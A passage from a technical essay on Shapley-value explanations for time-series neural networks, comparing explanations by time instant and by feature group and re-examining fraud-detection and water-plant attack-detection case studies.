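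It is tempting to take the highest-ranked instant and the highest-ranked channel and conclude that the evidence lies where they cross. That can point to a cell the model doesn't even use. In the model 3a₂ + 3a₃ + 4b₁, the instants receive 4, 3 and 3, and the channels receive 6 and 4. The top instant is 1 and the top channel is a, but a₁ does not appear in the model. (Bento and colleagues also look for important cells at such crossings in their cell-level method, but they include every instant and channel above a threshold, which makes this error less likely.)

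Similarly, we can't tell from a group's value whether its members interact with each other or with outsiders. Kępczyński and Skibski give the example of four people, A to D, where A and B together produce one unit of a good and C and D together produce another, with no other cooperation. Merging A with B gives a pair worth 1, but so does merging A with C, because that pair gets half of each unit.

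The same thing happens in a window with two channels and two instants. All three of these models give every instant and every channel a value of 1:

- a₁a₂ + b₁b₂, where each channel forms a pattern over time
- a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where the two channels form a pattern within each instant
- a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, where each pattern crosses both channels and instants

An engineer would want to know which of these the network had learned, because the first could mean two sensors are drifting separately and the second could mean a mismatch between them.

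Kępczyński and Skibski propose an alternative, the *Union Shapley value*, that does distinguish their two pairs. It gives a group a single player's share of each dividend that involves at least one of its members, no matter how many. A and B together get 1/2, while A and C get 1 because removing them would destroy both units. The drawback is that these values need not add up to the output. The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} get a total of 1, although the four people produce 2.

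### Effects that cancel

A group can receive a value of 0 even when the model depends strongly on it. For example, the model 3a₁ − 3a₂ uses only channel a, and its output is three times the channel's fall from one instant to the next. When both values are 1, the output is 0. The channel receives 0, while the two instants receive +3 and −3. Grouping by feature therefore makes channel a look irrelevant.

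The time-instant game likewise hides effects from different channels that cancel at the same instant. For example, the model 3a₁ − 3b₁ might compare the flow into a tank with the flow out of it in the same second. The instant receives 0, while the channels receive +3 and −3.

In both cases the other explanation reveals the effect, which is a good reason to compute both. But effects can also cancel in both directions at once. In the model

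$$3a_1-3a_2-3b_1+3b_2$$

every instant and every channel receives 0, although each of the four cells moves the output by 3. One could add this expression to any other model, with any coefficient in place of 3, and neither explanation of this window would change. The models f and g above differ by exactly such a pattern, since f − g = a₁ − a₂ − b₁ + b₂.

A player's effects can cancel across coalitions as well as across the cells inside it. In the model a₁ − 2a₁a₂, adding instant 1 raises the output by 1 if instant 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 if instant 2 is present. These effects average to 0, so the Shapley value of instant 1 is 0. Instant 1 still affects the prediction, because masking it while instant 2 is present raises the output from −1 to 0. A payment in a fraud model might behave this way if it looks suspicious alone but reassuring after a certain earlier event.

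Under the null-player property, a player that never changes the output always gets zero, but *Null importance* (2026) points out that a player that gets zero may still change the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a relevant feature gets a value of exactly 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value, and concludes that Shapley values should be expected to mislead decision makers. These constructions prove that this can happen, but they don't establish how often it happens in networks trained on real data. A relevant feature gets exactly zero only if its contributions cancel exactly, which must be rare. Partial cancellation doesn't require such a coincidence, and it is enough to push an important channel down the ranking.

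### When any one moment is enough

Redundancy is probably a more common reason for low values in time series, because an abnormal reading usually lasts for more than one time step. Suppose a sensor is abnormal in all ten seconds of the window, and the network outputs 1 if at least one second is abnormal and 0 otherwise. In the time-instant game, the first instant to arrive raises the output to 1 and the other nine add nothing. Each instant has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first, so each receives 0.1. In the feature-group game, the sensor is a single player and receives the full 1.

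The dividends give the same answer by a longer route. Every single instant has a dividend of +1, every pair −1, every set of three +1, and so on, with 1,023 sets in all. In the time-instant game, each instant's shares of these add up to 0.1. In the feature-group game, every set lies inside the one sensor, so nothing is split, and the 512 positive dividends and 511 negative ones leave 1. (*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* avoids such long lists by treating OR patterns as a separate kind of interaction, so that one term can replace all 1,023.)

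The instant's value is only 0.1 because nine other instants could have had the same effect. If those nine had been normal, this instant would have received the full value of 1 for the same reading. A low value may therefore mean either that an instant held weak evidence or that it held conclusive evidence also present at other instants.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose the network raises the alarm only if all ten seconds are abnormal. There is now only one nonzero dividend, worth 1, which is split equally among the ten instants, so each again receives 0.1. The sensor again receives 1. Both explanations are the same as for the first network, but masking a single second turns off only the second network's alarm. By symmetry, the values would be the same for any rule that raises the alarm when at least <i>k</i> of the ten seconds are abnormal, for any <i>k</i> from 1 to 10.

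Shapley values split credit between redundant inputs. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for the smallest case, two AI models that always give the same answer. Each receives 1/2 because either one is enough, although removing just one would not change the result. Similarly, if two sensor channels report the same fault and either would trigger the alarm, each gets half the credit.

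Redundancy can also distort the ranking of instants. Suppose a tank level is abnormal for the first nine seconds, and any one of these seconds is enough to add 0.63 to the output. In the tenth second, a valve reading adds an unrelated 0.10. The first nine instants split the 0.63 equally and get 0.07 each, so the tenth ranks first with 0.10. The feature-group game gives the tank level 0.63 and the valve 0.10. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe this problem for models with many dependent features, where informative features fall to the bottom of the list, below less useful independent ones.

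The water-plant network showed something close to the any-one-is-enough rule. When Franco de la Peña and colleagues slid the ten-second window past the end of an attack, one second at a time, the network kept predicting an anomaly as long as at least one abnormal second remained. In the last window it flagged, only the earliest instant contributed significantly. If the rule held exactly, each remaining abnormal instant's value would rise from a tenth of the total to a ninth, then an eighth, and finally the whole as the others dropped out, although no reading had become more abnormal. Comparing the size of an instant's value between windows would therefore be a mistake. The position of the high values is still useful, because if only the earliest second contributes, the operator can infer that the attack ended about nine seconds ago.

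A low value can also be mistaken for evidence of redundancy. Bento and colleagues examined a bank-account history with a fraud score of 0.84, in which the latest transaction received only 0.001 and a change to the account's settings four events earlier received 0.48. They take the low value as support for the idea that the earlier events were already enough to identify the account as compromised. That may well be right, but redundancy alone would not produce a value so close to zero. If the transaction had raised the score by itself, it would have received credit in every ordering that added it before the other evidence. The 0.001 suggests that it added almost nothing even without the earlier events, or that its positive and negative effects cancelled. Masking the latest transaction and running the model once more would test whether the earlier events were enough.

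Conversely, a positive value doesn't prove that a moment was necessary. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three variables in a chain, which we can think of as successive readings of a drifting quantity. Each reading equals the previous one plus some noise, and the outcome depends directly only on the third. The value function measures how much of the variation in the outcome a set of readings accounts for. Averaged over all six orders, the readings receive 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The first gets 1/3 although it adds nothing once the others are known, because it is informative in the orders where it arrives first. (With background masking, a model that used only the third reading would give the first one zero.)

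### Which questions each explanation can answer

The time-instant game can show when the evidence for an alarm entered the window, whether that evidence is about to leave it, and whether a fraud model is reacting to the latest payment or to something weeks earlier. The boundary between instants with almost no value and instants with clearly positive values is a better guide to the start of an attack than the highest value, because ten equally abnormal seconds may all get the same small share. However, the boundary marks the first evidence that affected the network, which could come some time after the intruders began, especially if they changed a reading slowly.

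The feature-group game shows which groups of features most influenced the model's output. It can direct an engineer to a device or a treatment stage, or show a bank that its model depends heavily on a customer's age. It works well when evidence persists over time, because repeated readings from one sensor all belong to the same player. The device with the highest value is the one whose readings moved the output most, but the fault may be upstream.

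Neither explanation can establish that a particular channel mattered at a particular instant, except in simple cases. For example, if only one instant has a nonzero value and no contributions have cancelled out, the evidence must lie in that instant, and the channel values show which channels mattered then. Kim and Park object to both groupings because a pattern often involves certain channels during a certain stretch of time. Their method instead treats blocks of channels and time as the players.

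The values also don't show whether the alarm would have gone off without a particular instant or device. They average over all coalitions, but the answer depends only on the coalition in which everything except that instant or device is real. Checking this takes a single value of v, which is worth computing before dismissing an instant or device because of a low score.

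## Does it matter whether inputs are grouped before or after the calculation?

An analyst who wants one value per device can treat each device as a player, or give every cell its own Shapley value and add up each device's cells afterwards. The second method gives a *summed Shapley value*, which Jullum and colleagues call "post-grouped Shapley". Summed and grouped values divide the same amount, f(X) − v(∅), among the devices, but they don't always divide it the same way.

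They don't, as the model f = 2a₃ + 6a₁a₃b₃ shows. With one player per cell, the interaction's dividend of 6 splits three ways. Cells a₁ and b₃ get 2 each, and a₃ gets 2 plus the 2 it earns alone, or 4. Adding these up by instant and by channel gives:

| | Summed | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Instant 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Instant 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Instant 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Channel a | 6 | 5 |
| Channel b | 2 | 3 |

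### Where the gap comes from

Take a set of cells R with dividend Δ(R). In the cell-by-cell game every cell of R gets an equal part, so a group G that holds |R ∩ G| of the |R| cells collects that fraction of the dividend. In the grouped game G gets 1/k(R), where k(R) is the number of groups that R touches. The difference between the two values is therefore

$$\phi_G-\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i=\sum_{R\,:\,R\cap G\neq\varnothing}\Delta(R)\left[\frac{1}{k(R)}-\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R|}\right]$$

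The bracket is zero if R lies inside one group, or if R has the same number of cells in every group it touches. A pair of cells always meets one of these conditions, because its cells are either in the same group or in two different groups. So a gap requires an interaction of at least three cells, spread unevenly across groups. In the example, the interaction has two cells in instant 3 and one in instant 1. Summing gives 4 of its 6 to instant 3 and 2 to instant 1, while grouping gives 3 to each.

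Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022), in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*, derive much the same result for Shapley values that divide up a model's accuracy instead of a single prediction. They suggest using the gap to measure the higher-order interactions a model has learned between groups. With background masking and exact values, a gap proves that such an interaction exists. But interactions can also exist without a gap, because a four-cell interaction with two cells in each of two groups leaves none, and gaps from different interactions can cancel.

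For any single positive dividend, summing favours the group with more cells in the interaction. But redundant patterns have dividends of both signs, and the net effect can then go the other way. Suppose a tank level is abnormal in nine cells, a valve is abnormal in one, and the network outputs 1 when it raises the alarm and 0 otherwise. Here are three rules it might have learned:

| The alarm needs | Summed: tank, valve | Grouped: tank, valve |
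|---|---|---|
| all nine tank readings and the valve reading | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| at least one tank reading and the valve reading | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| any one of the ten readings | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the first and third rules, all ten cells play the same role, so each gets 0.1. In the second, the valve reading completes the pattern unless it is added before every tank reading, which happens in one order out of ten, so it gets 0.9. The nine tank readings share the remaining 0.1 because any one of them can replace another. Yet masking the whole tank channel would turn off the alarm, just as masking the valve would.

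In a time series, a brief event that must coincide with a long-lasting one can therefore get most of the summed credit simply because the long-lasting event has many interchangeable cells.

### When the two must agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that grouped and summed values are equal under two conditions:

- The model is a sum of separate functions, one per group: $f(x)=\sum_i f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})$.
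- The groups are statistically independent of each other.

The second condition is there because they use *conditional* masking, in which the fillers for the masked inputs must be plausible given the inputs that remain. For example, if the kept cells show a high tank level, the fillers for the tank's other cells will tend to be high too. Formally, v(S) is the expected output given the kept values, $E[f(x)\mid x_S]$.

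The proof starts by splitting that expectation up:

$$v(S)=\sum_i E\bigl[f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})\mid x_S\bigr]=\sum_i E\bigl[f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})\mid x_{S\cap G_i}\bigr]$$

The first step holds because $f$ is a sum over groups. The second uses independence: cells outside a group carry no information about it, so we can drop them. This requires each group to be independent of all the others jointly, not just pairwise. The game is now a sum of smaller games, one per group, and each cell affects only its own group's game. By efficiency, the Shapley values of the cells in $G_i$ add up to $f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})-E[f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})]$.

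The grouped value is the same number. Adding the whole group to any coalition of other groups raises v by exactly that amount, so the average over coalitions is that amount too. In terms of dividends, no interaction crosses a group boundary, so the two methods have nothing to split differently. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the result from the Shapley value to any linear division rule that distributes the full total and gives nothing to null players.

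With background masking, which ShaTS and TimeSHAP use, the first condition is enough. The filler values don't depend on the kept values, so an additive model gives an additive game even if the groups are strongly correlated.

Jullum and colleagues say that models rarely meet these conditions in practice, and models of time windows are especially unlikely to. If the groups are instants, the first condition requires the model to score each instant separately and add up the scores. Such a model can't respond to a rise, a delay or a sequence of events, which is usually the reason for giving it a window. If the groups are channels, a model could meet the condition by running one small network per sensor and adding the outputs, but it would miss any mismatch between sensors.

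The effect of grouping before or after the calculation also depends on which output is explained. A logistic regression on the window's cells computes a weighted sum, the log-odds, and then converts it to a probability. The log-odds are additive for any grouping, but the conversion makes each cell's effect on the probability depend on all the others. For the same model, the two approaches can therefore give the same result for the log-odds and different results for the probability.

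Independence is even less realistic. A tank level at one second nearly determines the level at the next, and sensors in one plant respond to the same water. But the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With background masking, for example, a model can have any number of pairwise interactions between groups and still show no gap.

### What the simulations found

To see what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues ran simulations with ten features drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Each feature had mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They divided the features either into three groups of four, four and two, or into five pairs.

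The researchers explained 100 test observations for each of six models. Three were linear models: one with no interactions, one with products of features in the same group, and one with products of features in different groups. The other three followed the same pattern but replaced the linear terms with cosines and the products with a nonlinear function of two features, ab + ab² + a²b. The researchers scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1. For each observation, they measured the *mean absolute deviation*, which is the absolute difference between the grouped and summed values, averaged over groups.

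With uncorrelated features, all three linear models had almost no gap, even the one with products across groups. The gap grew with correlation in all three and was larger with three groups than with five. The first two cosine models behaved similarly.

A further experiment, using the linear and cosine models with interactions inside groups, separated correlation inside groups from correlation between them. With the correlation inside groups fixed at 0.87, the gap stayed small when the correlation between groups was low. Any increase in between-group correlation widened the gap in the three-group division, but only a strong correlation did so in the five-group division.

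Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups may add variance to the summed values. Part of the difference may also come from how the deviation is calculated, since it is an average per group and five groups divide the same output into smaller pieces.

The dividends explain why the product terms made no difference without correlation. If all the features are independent, conditional masking gives the same results as background masking. A product of two features then produces dividends only for the pair and for each feature alone, and none of these dividends can create a difference between grouping before and after the calculation.

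Correlation changes this because a kept feature carries information about the masked ones. Suppose three readings each have mean 0, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the model outputs the third reading. In the case being explained, all three readings equal 1. If only the first or only the second is known, the expected output is 0.5. If both are known, it is 0.67 rather than their sum of 1, because their information overlaps. Once the third is known, the output is 1 and the other two add nothing. The set of all three readings therefore has a dividend of 1/3, even though the model uses only one of them.

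If the first two readings form one group and the third forms another, the grouped values are 0.33 and 0.67, and the summed values are 0.39 and 0.61. Each group's two values differ by 0.06, which is one-sixth of that dividend and matches the formula.

Even correlation inside a single group can make the summed values differ from the grouped values if the model also has an interaction across groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies x₂ by x₃, where x₁ and x₂ form one group and x₃ forms another. The groups are independent and all inputs have mean zero. Each group's value is half of x₂x₃. But if x₁ helps to predict x₂, the summed values differ from this by $\tfrac{1}{6}E[x_2\mid x_1]\,x_3$, because x₁ gets some credit for the interaction even though the model doesn't use it. With background masking, x₁ would get no credit and the summed and grouped values would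 match.

None of the six simulated models has an interaction among three or more features, so with background masking, all six would have a gap of exactly zero at every correlation. The simulations show how large a gap conditional masking can create, but they don't include the higher-order interactions that a neural network is likely to learn.

### A result that doesn't fit

Jullum and colleagues report one result that seems to contradict this. The third cosine model, the one with interactions across groups, shows a large gap even when the features are uncorrelated, and the gap does not appear to grow with correlation. They interpret this as a difference between linear and nonlinear interactions.

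But every term in that model's published formula involves only one or two features. If the features are independent, sets of three or more have no dividends, however nonlinear the terms are, so the exact grouped and summed values must be identical.

Random error probably doesn't explain this result. Jullum and colleagues estimate each conditional expectation from 1,000 random draws, and they note that this keeps the measured gap slightly above zero even where it should be zero in theory. But since every model has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in one of these averages is at most about 1/√1000, or 0.03, and the errors in the resulting gaps should be no larger than that. Sampling error would also affect both cosine models about equally, since they have the same kind of nonlinear terms, the same scaling and the same number of draws. Yet the second cosine model behaves like its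 linear counterpart.

A more likely explanation is that the published formula doesn't match the code that produced the results, for example because a term accidentally combined three features. Confirming this inference would require rerunning the experiment. The later workshop paper by Jullum and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it omits the simulations and refers to the earlier report for the comparison. Until someone reruns the experiment, the result is poor evidence that nonlinear interactions between pairs of features can make the two methods differ.

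### Which one should an analyst use?

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values. Their main argument is that when the groups are the players, grouped Shapley values are the only division with all four Shapley properties. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024), a paper on economic models, states this uniqueness result for any fixed set of groups. Summed values are therefore not, in general, Shapley values of the group game.

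Summed values keep efficiency and additivity, but they can break symmetry and the null-player property. In the term 6a₁a₃b₃, instants 1 and 3 are equally necessary, so symmetry requires equal shares, but summing gives them 2 and 4. Summing can also assign nonzero values to null players. In the model a₁b₁ − a₁a₂b₁, with all real values equal to 1 and all background values 0, the output stays at 0 whichever whole channels are masked, but the summed values are −1/6 for channel a and +1/6 for channel b.

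Another argument is that an explanation shouldn't depend on how the data are encoded. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) make this argument in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, for categories that the model receives as several yes-or-no inputs. They tested a model with one three-way category and three continuous features, using conditional masking. Calculating a Shapley value for each yes-or-no input and then summing them gave the category a very different value from the one it had as a single variable, sometimes with the opposite sign, and also distorted the values of the continuous features. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new observations, and they strongly recommend treating the inputs as one group.

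The same argument applies to the sampling rate of a time series. Suppose the plant logged the tank level twice as often, filling 18 abnormal cells instead of nine. The tank's summed share would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 under the rule that requires every reading, and fall from 0.10 to 0.05 under the rule that requires the valve and at least one tank reading. The grouped share would stay at 0.5 under both rules.

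A defender of summing can reply that summed values correctly describe a different game, in which a coalition may keep part of a channel. In the a₁b₁ − a₁a₂b₁ example, the grouped values are 0 even though individual cells affect the output. Kępczyński and Skibski show that summing has its own axiomatic basis, which relies on a property they call Group Proportionality. They don't recommend summing, though, because it ignores how the members of a group depend on each other.

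The practical case for summing is stronger. Unlike grouped values, cell values show which readings inside a group mattered. An analyst can also add up one table of cell values by second, by device or by treatment stage, and the device totals will always add up to the stage totals. With grouped values, the sum for a stage's devices can differ from the value of the stage treated as one player, for the same reason that a sum of cell values can. Miroshnikov and colleagues also point out that grouped values must be recalculated for each new grouping.

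That calculation can't be avoided by converting one kind of value into the other. Jullum and colleagues know of no general conversion, and a simple example rules out any that uses the cell values alone. The models 2a₁ + 4a₃ + 2b₃ and 2a₃ + 6a₁a₃b₃ have the same cell values, but their grouped instant values are 2, 0 and 6 for the first model and 3, 0 and 5 for the second.

Still, the ability to regroup cell values has limited benefit, because a new calculation with a few groups takes little computation, whereas accurate values for hundreds of cells take a lot. Summing also carries any errors in the cell estimates into the group totals, as may have happened with the tampered sensor in the water plant. Summing makes the most sense when the window is small, the model is fast, and the analyst wants the cell values anyway.

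Grouped values are the better choice for an engineer who will inspect or replace whole devices, because they depend only on what happens when a device's readings are all present or all masked. If the engineer also needs detail within each device, Owen values can divide a device's grouped value among its cells without changing the total.

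## What have the two groupings revealed about real models?

Two research teams have each explained a trained network both by instant and by feature group. Bento and colleagues did this in 2021 with a network for detecting stolen bank accounts, and Franco de la Peña and colleagues did it in 2025 with the network that monitors the water plant. Nobody knew which events or features the fraud network should rely on, so Bento's team had to check its explanations against what fraud analysts know. The water plant researchers knew which device each attack had targeted, so they could count correct and incorrect explanations.

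### A fraud alarm, event by event

The fraud network belonged to Feedzai, a fraud-detection company where most of the team worked. Its data consisted of about 20 million events from real accounts. About 70% were logins, 20% were transactions, and 10% were *enrolments*, which are changes such as a new password or a login from a new device. The network is recurrent and gives every transaction a fraud score. On test data, it caught 79.9% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89% of legitimate cases.

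Bento and colleagues explained the first alarm in every history that contained one, event by event, and averaged the results. The latest event received 0.28, or 41% of the score, and earlier events received the rest. A method that perturbs only the current input would have attributed the whole score to the latest event. The four preceding events averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 each, and older ones averaged about zero. In many individual histories, though, an event between 5 and 20 steps back still had a high value, so the network can retain evidence for at least that long.

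The event just before the latest one averaged only 0.06, less than the events on either side of it. It was often the login that preceded the payment, and logins rarely receive high attributions. The dip therefore comes from the order in which people use a bank's website, and isn't evidence that the network loses information about the previous event.

The choice of alarms probably affects the 41%, because each was the first on its account. The network had scored each account's earlier transactions below the threshold, so something since the last of them must have pushed the score above it. Looking only at first alarms therefore favours recent events. The latest event might well have a smaller share in later alarms on the same account.

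One of the two histories that Bento and colleagues describe in detail looks like a later alarm. It is the account with a score of 0.84 discussed earlier, and the last five of its 286 events received these values:

| Steps before the latest event | Event | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Enrolment | 0.48 |
| 3 | Login | 0.049 |
| 2 | Transaction | 0.089 |
| 1 | Transaction | 0.24 |
| 0 | Transaction being scored | 0.001 |

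These values add up to 0.859, slightly more than the score, so the other 281 events must have lowered it a little. In the other history, with 47 events and a score of 0.57, the latest transaction received 0.36 and a transaction four steps earlier received 0.17. The three logins between them received almost nothing. After pruning, both histories had few enough players to compute the values exactly, so sampling error isn't a concern.

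In the longer history, the enrolment, the login and the first transaction match a pattern fraud analysts know from many stolen accounts, in which a thief changes the account's settings, logs in and starts moving money. The researchers used the explanation to find the right part of a long record, and they recognised the pattern when they looked up the event types.

It is less clear that the network recognises the pattern as a sequence. The login in the middle received only 0.049, and the values don't show whether the order of events mattered. A network that treats any settings change near a transfer as suspicious could produce similar values. One could test this by masking only the login, or by moving the enrolment to after the transactions, and measuring how far the score falls.

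### The same network, feature by feature

In the feature explanations for the same set of alarms, transaction type, such as a transfer to another bank, had the highest average value at 0.29. Event type came next at 0.092, followed by the client's age at 0.090. Features of the internet address and location averaged between 0.03 and 0.08. A few features lowered the score on average, including the account's branch and the type of security token. Bento and colleagues consider this reasonable because these features relate to authentication and can give confidence that an event is legitimate.

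In the fraud model, two features had Shapley values of exactly zero in every history. These zeros led the fraud team to check the raw data, where they found that each feature had the same value throughout. Masking such a feature replaces a constant with its own average, which changes nothing. The water-plant team had removed its constant devices before training.

The high value for age raised the question of whether the network was treating older clients unfairly. Bento and colleagues later audited it for bias and found a higher rate of false positives among older clients. Only the feature explanation could have prompted that audit. A client's age is nearly the same at every event, so masking one event leaves it visible at all the others. The event explanation spreads the influence of age over the whole history and mixes it with the influence of everything else that happened.

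The audit confirms a disparity but doesn't establish that the age feature caused it. Other features that differ between older and younger clients could have the same effect. Bento and colleagues note that older clients are also more often victims of fraud, so a network can learn a real statistical relationship and still flag more innocent older people. One could test whether the age feature is the cause by replacing every client's age with a typical value and recounting the false positives. The published study reports neither that test nor the size of the disparity.

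The average of 0.090 also comes only from flagged histories, where features that raise the score are bound to be overrepresented. It doesn't measure how age affects the transactions that pass, which are the large majority.

The feature explanation, conversely, cannot show which events mattered. In the longer history, it ranked transaction type, event type, client age and location highest. The location led the researchers to a mismatch between where the enrolment took place and where the account had been used before. But the feature explanation could not have shown that the transaction being scored contributed almost nothing, because it masks each feature across all 286 events at once.

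For the shorter history, the researchers used the event and feature explanations together. The latest transaction was the top event, and the amount was one of the top features. The raw data confirmed that the latest amount was unusually high, and TimeSHAP's cell values also supported this reading. Another top feature concerned the internet address. Its value was common in the data and looked harmless, but the address belonged to a cloud hosting company, which the experts found suspicious for a bank customer. The explanation could only identify the feature, so people had to work out why it mattered.

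### Watching an attack pass through the window

The water-plant records cover seven days of normal operation followed by four days that included 36 attacks. The network is a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes each window forwards and backwards. It was trained on examples labelled normal or attack. The test data contained parts of 28 attacks, and the network detected 21 of them. For 19 of those 21, it classified every window correctly.

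To explain the network by instant, Franco de la Peña and colleagues moved the ten-second window forward one second at a time and drew the Shapley values as a heatmap. Each column is a window, and each row is a position within it. When an attack starts, the first abnormal second enters at the last position and moves back one place with each new window, so high values form a diagonal band. If the network had relied mainly on one position, the band would have been horizontal.

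Nine of the 21 detected attacks started or ended within the test data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that in all nine, the high values followed the abnormal seconds in this way. They show one example, the end of Attack 1, where the change is much less clear in the summed KernelSHAP values.

This evidence is encouraging, but it rests on looking at pictures. The researchers knew to the second when each attack began or ended, so they could have estimated that time from the values and reported the error. Without that error, it is hard to say how much better the grouped values are, or whether a simpler method, such as masking one instant at a time, would have done as well.

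The example points to a weakness in the network. Each window has the label of its final second, so the correct answer becomes "normal" as soon as the attack stops. The network keeps the alarm on while any abnormal second remains in the window, so it can turn the alarm off up to nine seconds late. Comparing the predictions with the labels would reveal these late alarms, and the Shapley values for each instant explain them. Grouping by device would probably have highlighted the same device as during the attack, without showing that its abnormal readings were already in the past.

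### Finding the attacked device

For the feature-group game, Franco de la Peña and colleagues computed each device's share of the total in every window, averaged the shares over the attack, and named the device with the highest average as the source. They repeated the procedure with the six treatment stages, and then with KernelSHAP's cell values, summed by device and by stage.

They report that ShaTS identified an attacked device in 14 of the 21 attacks and the summed values did so in six, but a recount from their results table gives 13 and five. The reported totals for the stages, 19 and eight, match the table. The difference in the device totals may come from a single attack. In Attacks 26 and 30, both methods ranked pump P102 first, although the intruders had tampered with P101 and other devices. Counting one of these attacks as correct would add one to both totals.

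| Number of attacks, out of 21 | ShaTS | Summed KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Top device was attacked (reported) | 14 | 6 |
| Top device was attacked (recount) | 13 | 5 |
| Top stage was attacked | 19 | 8 |
| Top device belongs to an attacked stage | 20 | 11 |

The last row is also counted from the table. An operator who only wanted to identify the stage would have done slightly better by taking the stage of the top-ranked device than by running a separate explanation with stages as players.

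Eight of the attacks had two or three targets, and identifying any one of them counts as correct. The 13 attacks with a single target are a stricter test. ShaTS identified the right device in ten of them, and the summed values did so in three. No method could have identified all 13 targets, because the target of Attack 4, the valve MV504, isn't among the network's inputs.

Individual attacks show more than the totals:

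| Attack | Target | Top device, ShaTS | Top device, summed | Top stage, ShaTS | Top stage, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | MV303 (stage 3) | MV301, 40.7% | P101, 10.1% | 3, 70.8% | 3, 39.4% |
| 19 | AIT504 (stage 5) | AIT504, 91.7% | AIT201, 17.9% | 5, 82.2% | 2, 39.0% |
| 34 | P101 (stage 1) | P101, 9.1% | FIT101, 7.9% | 4, 41.2% | 1, 23.3% |

Attack 19, the AIT504 case described earlier, is the clearest success for ShaTS. The summed values were nearly tied between stages as well as between devices, with 39.0% for stage 2 and 38.7% for stage 5, where the attack took place.

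In Attack 17, neither method ranked the tampered valve among its top three devices. ShaTS gave 40.7% of the credit to another valve in the same stage, while the summed values spread it thinly, with 10.1% for a pump in stage 1. Both methods identified the right stage, ShaTS by a much wider margin.

In Attack 34, ShaTS pointed to different parts of the plant depending on the size of the groups, even though the network and windows were the same. By device, it correctly ranked pump P101 first, but only by 9.1% to 8.7%. By stage, it ranked stage 4 far ahead, although P101 belongs to stage 1. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error in the device values, since the stage values are exact. But exact values could also disagree, because merging devices changes how the formula divides their interactions. An operator shouldn't treat the leading device as the source when it has only 9% of the credit.

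### Did grouping make the difference?

Franco de la Peña and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to grouping before the calculation, which they think preserves dependencies over time that separate cell values break up. But the comparison also changed other things.

One difference between KernelSHAP and ShaTS was the amount of sampling. KernelSHAP used only about five coalitions per cell value, while ShaTS drew more than 800 per device and computed the value function v twice for each coalition, or roughly 70,000 times in all. ShaTS therefore had about 20 times as much data to estimate about a sixteenth as many values.

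The software's default settings may also have mattered. The researchers used version 0.46.0 of the SHAP library and mention no change to its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a regression from fitting noise. According to SHAP's documentation, the default setting before version 0.47.0 automatically switched regularisation on when the sample covered less than 20% of all possible coalitions. A sample of 3,428 out of 2⁶⁹⁰ coalitions is far below that threshold.

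The library then uses a *lasso*, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many weak ones to exactly zero. It sets the strength of the penalty using the Akaike information criterion. The lasso works well if a few inputs have large effects and the rest have none. But a slow-moving sensor's effect is spread over ten similar cells, each with a small value, and the lasso may drop most of them. The missing credit then goes to the remaining cells, because the regression forces the values to add up to the correct total. The attacked sensor could therefore lose credit to other devices, although nobody has checked whether it did.

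The number of features SHAP keeps is the first setting to check when repeating the comparison. The default has been ten since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. With that default, at most ten of the water plant's 690 cells would have a nonzero value, so at least 34 of its 44 devices would automatically get zero.

Random sampling error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Each reported share is an average over all the windows of an attack, which should cancel much of the noise. The errors also follow a pattern. The summed values ranked the flow sensor FIT101 first in eight of the 21 attacks, none of which targeted it. They ranked stage 1 or stage 2 first in 17 attacks, although only eight involved either stage. Always choosing stage 1 would have given seven correct answers, one fewer than the summed values gave.

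A consistent bias fits this pattern better. Either regularisation or the network itself could cause one. When every cell is a player, a smooth sensor reading becomes a jagged mix of real and background values, and a valve can appear to be both open and shut. If such inputs from the first two stages strongly affect the network's output, even exact Shapley values for the cells would give those stages too much credit. The gap would then result from the choice of players.

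One of the artificial-data tests by Zhao and colleagues suggests that cell values can still identify the right channels when they are estimated well. Only two of the eight features in that test affected the outcome, and three different estimators of cell values all ranked those two highest. However, the values explained forecast errors, so the test isn't a repeat of the water-plant comparison.

Two more runs would largely settle the question. Running KernelSHAP without regularisation and with the 44 devices as players would separate the effect of grouping from the effect of the ShaTS estimator. Estimating the cell values with more and more coalitions until the device totals stop changing would show how much of the gap came from undersampling. For now, the study is good evidence that ShaTS works better than KernelSHAP's default settings on this network, but much weaker evidence that grouped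 values are better than accurate cell values summed by device.

### Does the right device mean the right explanation?

The scoring assumes that a good explanation identifies the device that the intruders tampered with, but Shapley values describe the network rather than the plant. If the network detected an attack on a pump from the drop in flow downstream, the correct explanation would identify the flow sensor, and the scoring would count it as an error.

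ShaTS missed the target in Attacks 22 and 37, which both involved a pump called P501. Both times it gave the most credit to the same three sensors in the same order, two flow sensors (FIT504 and FIT503) followed by a pressure sensor (PIT502), all in the same stage as the pump. It also missed in Attack 1, where the intruders tampered with a valve and ShaTS ranked a tank-level sensor and a flow sensor from the valve's stage highest. The network had probably learned to recognise what these attacks did to the water. In seven of the eight attacks where ShaTS missed the target, its top device was in an attacked stage. The same was true in six of the 16 attacks that the summed values missed.

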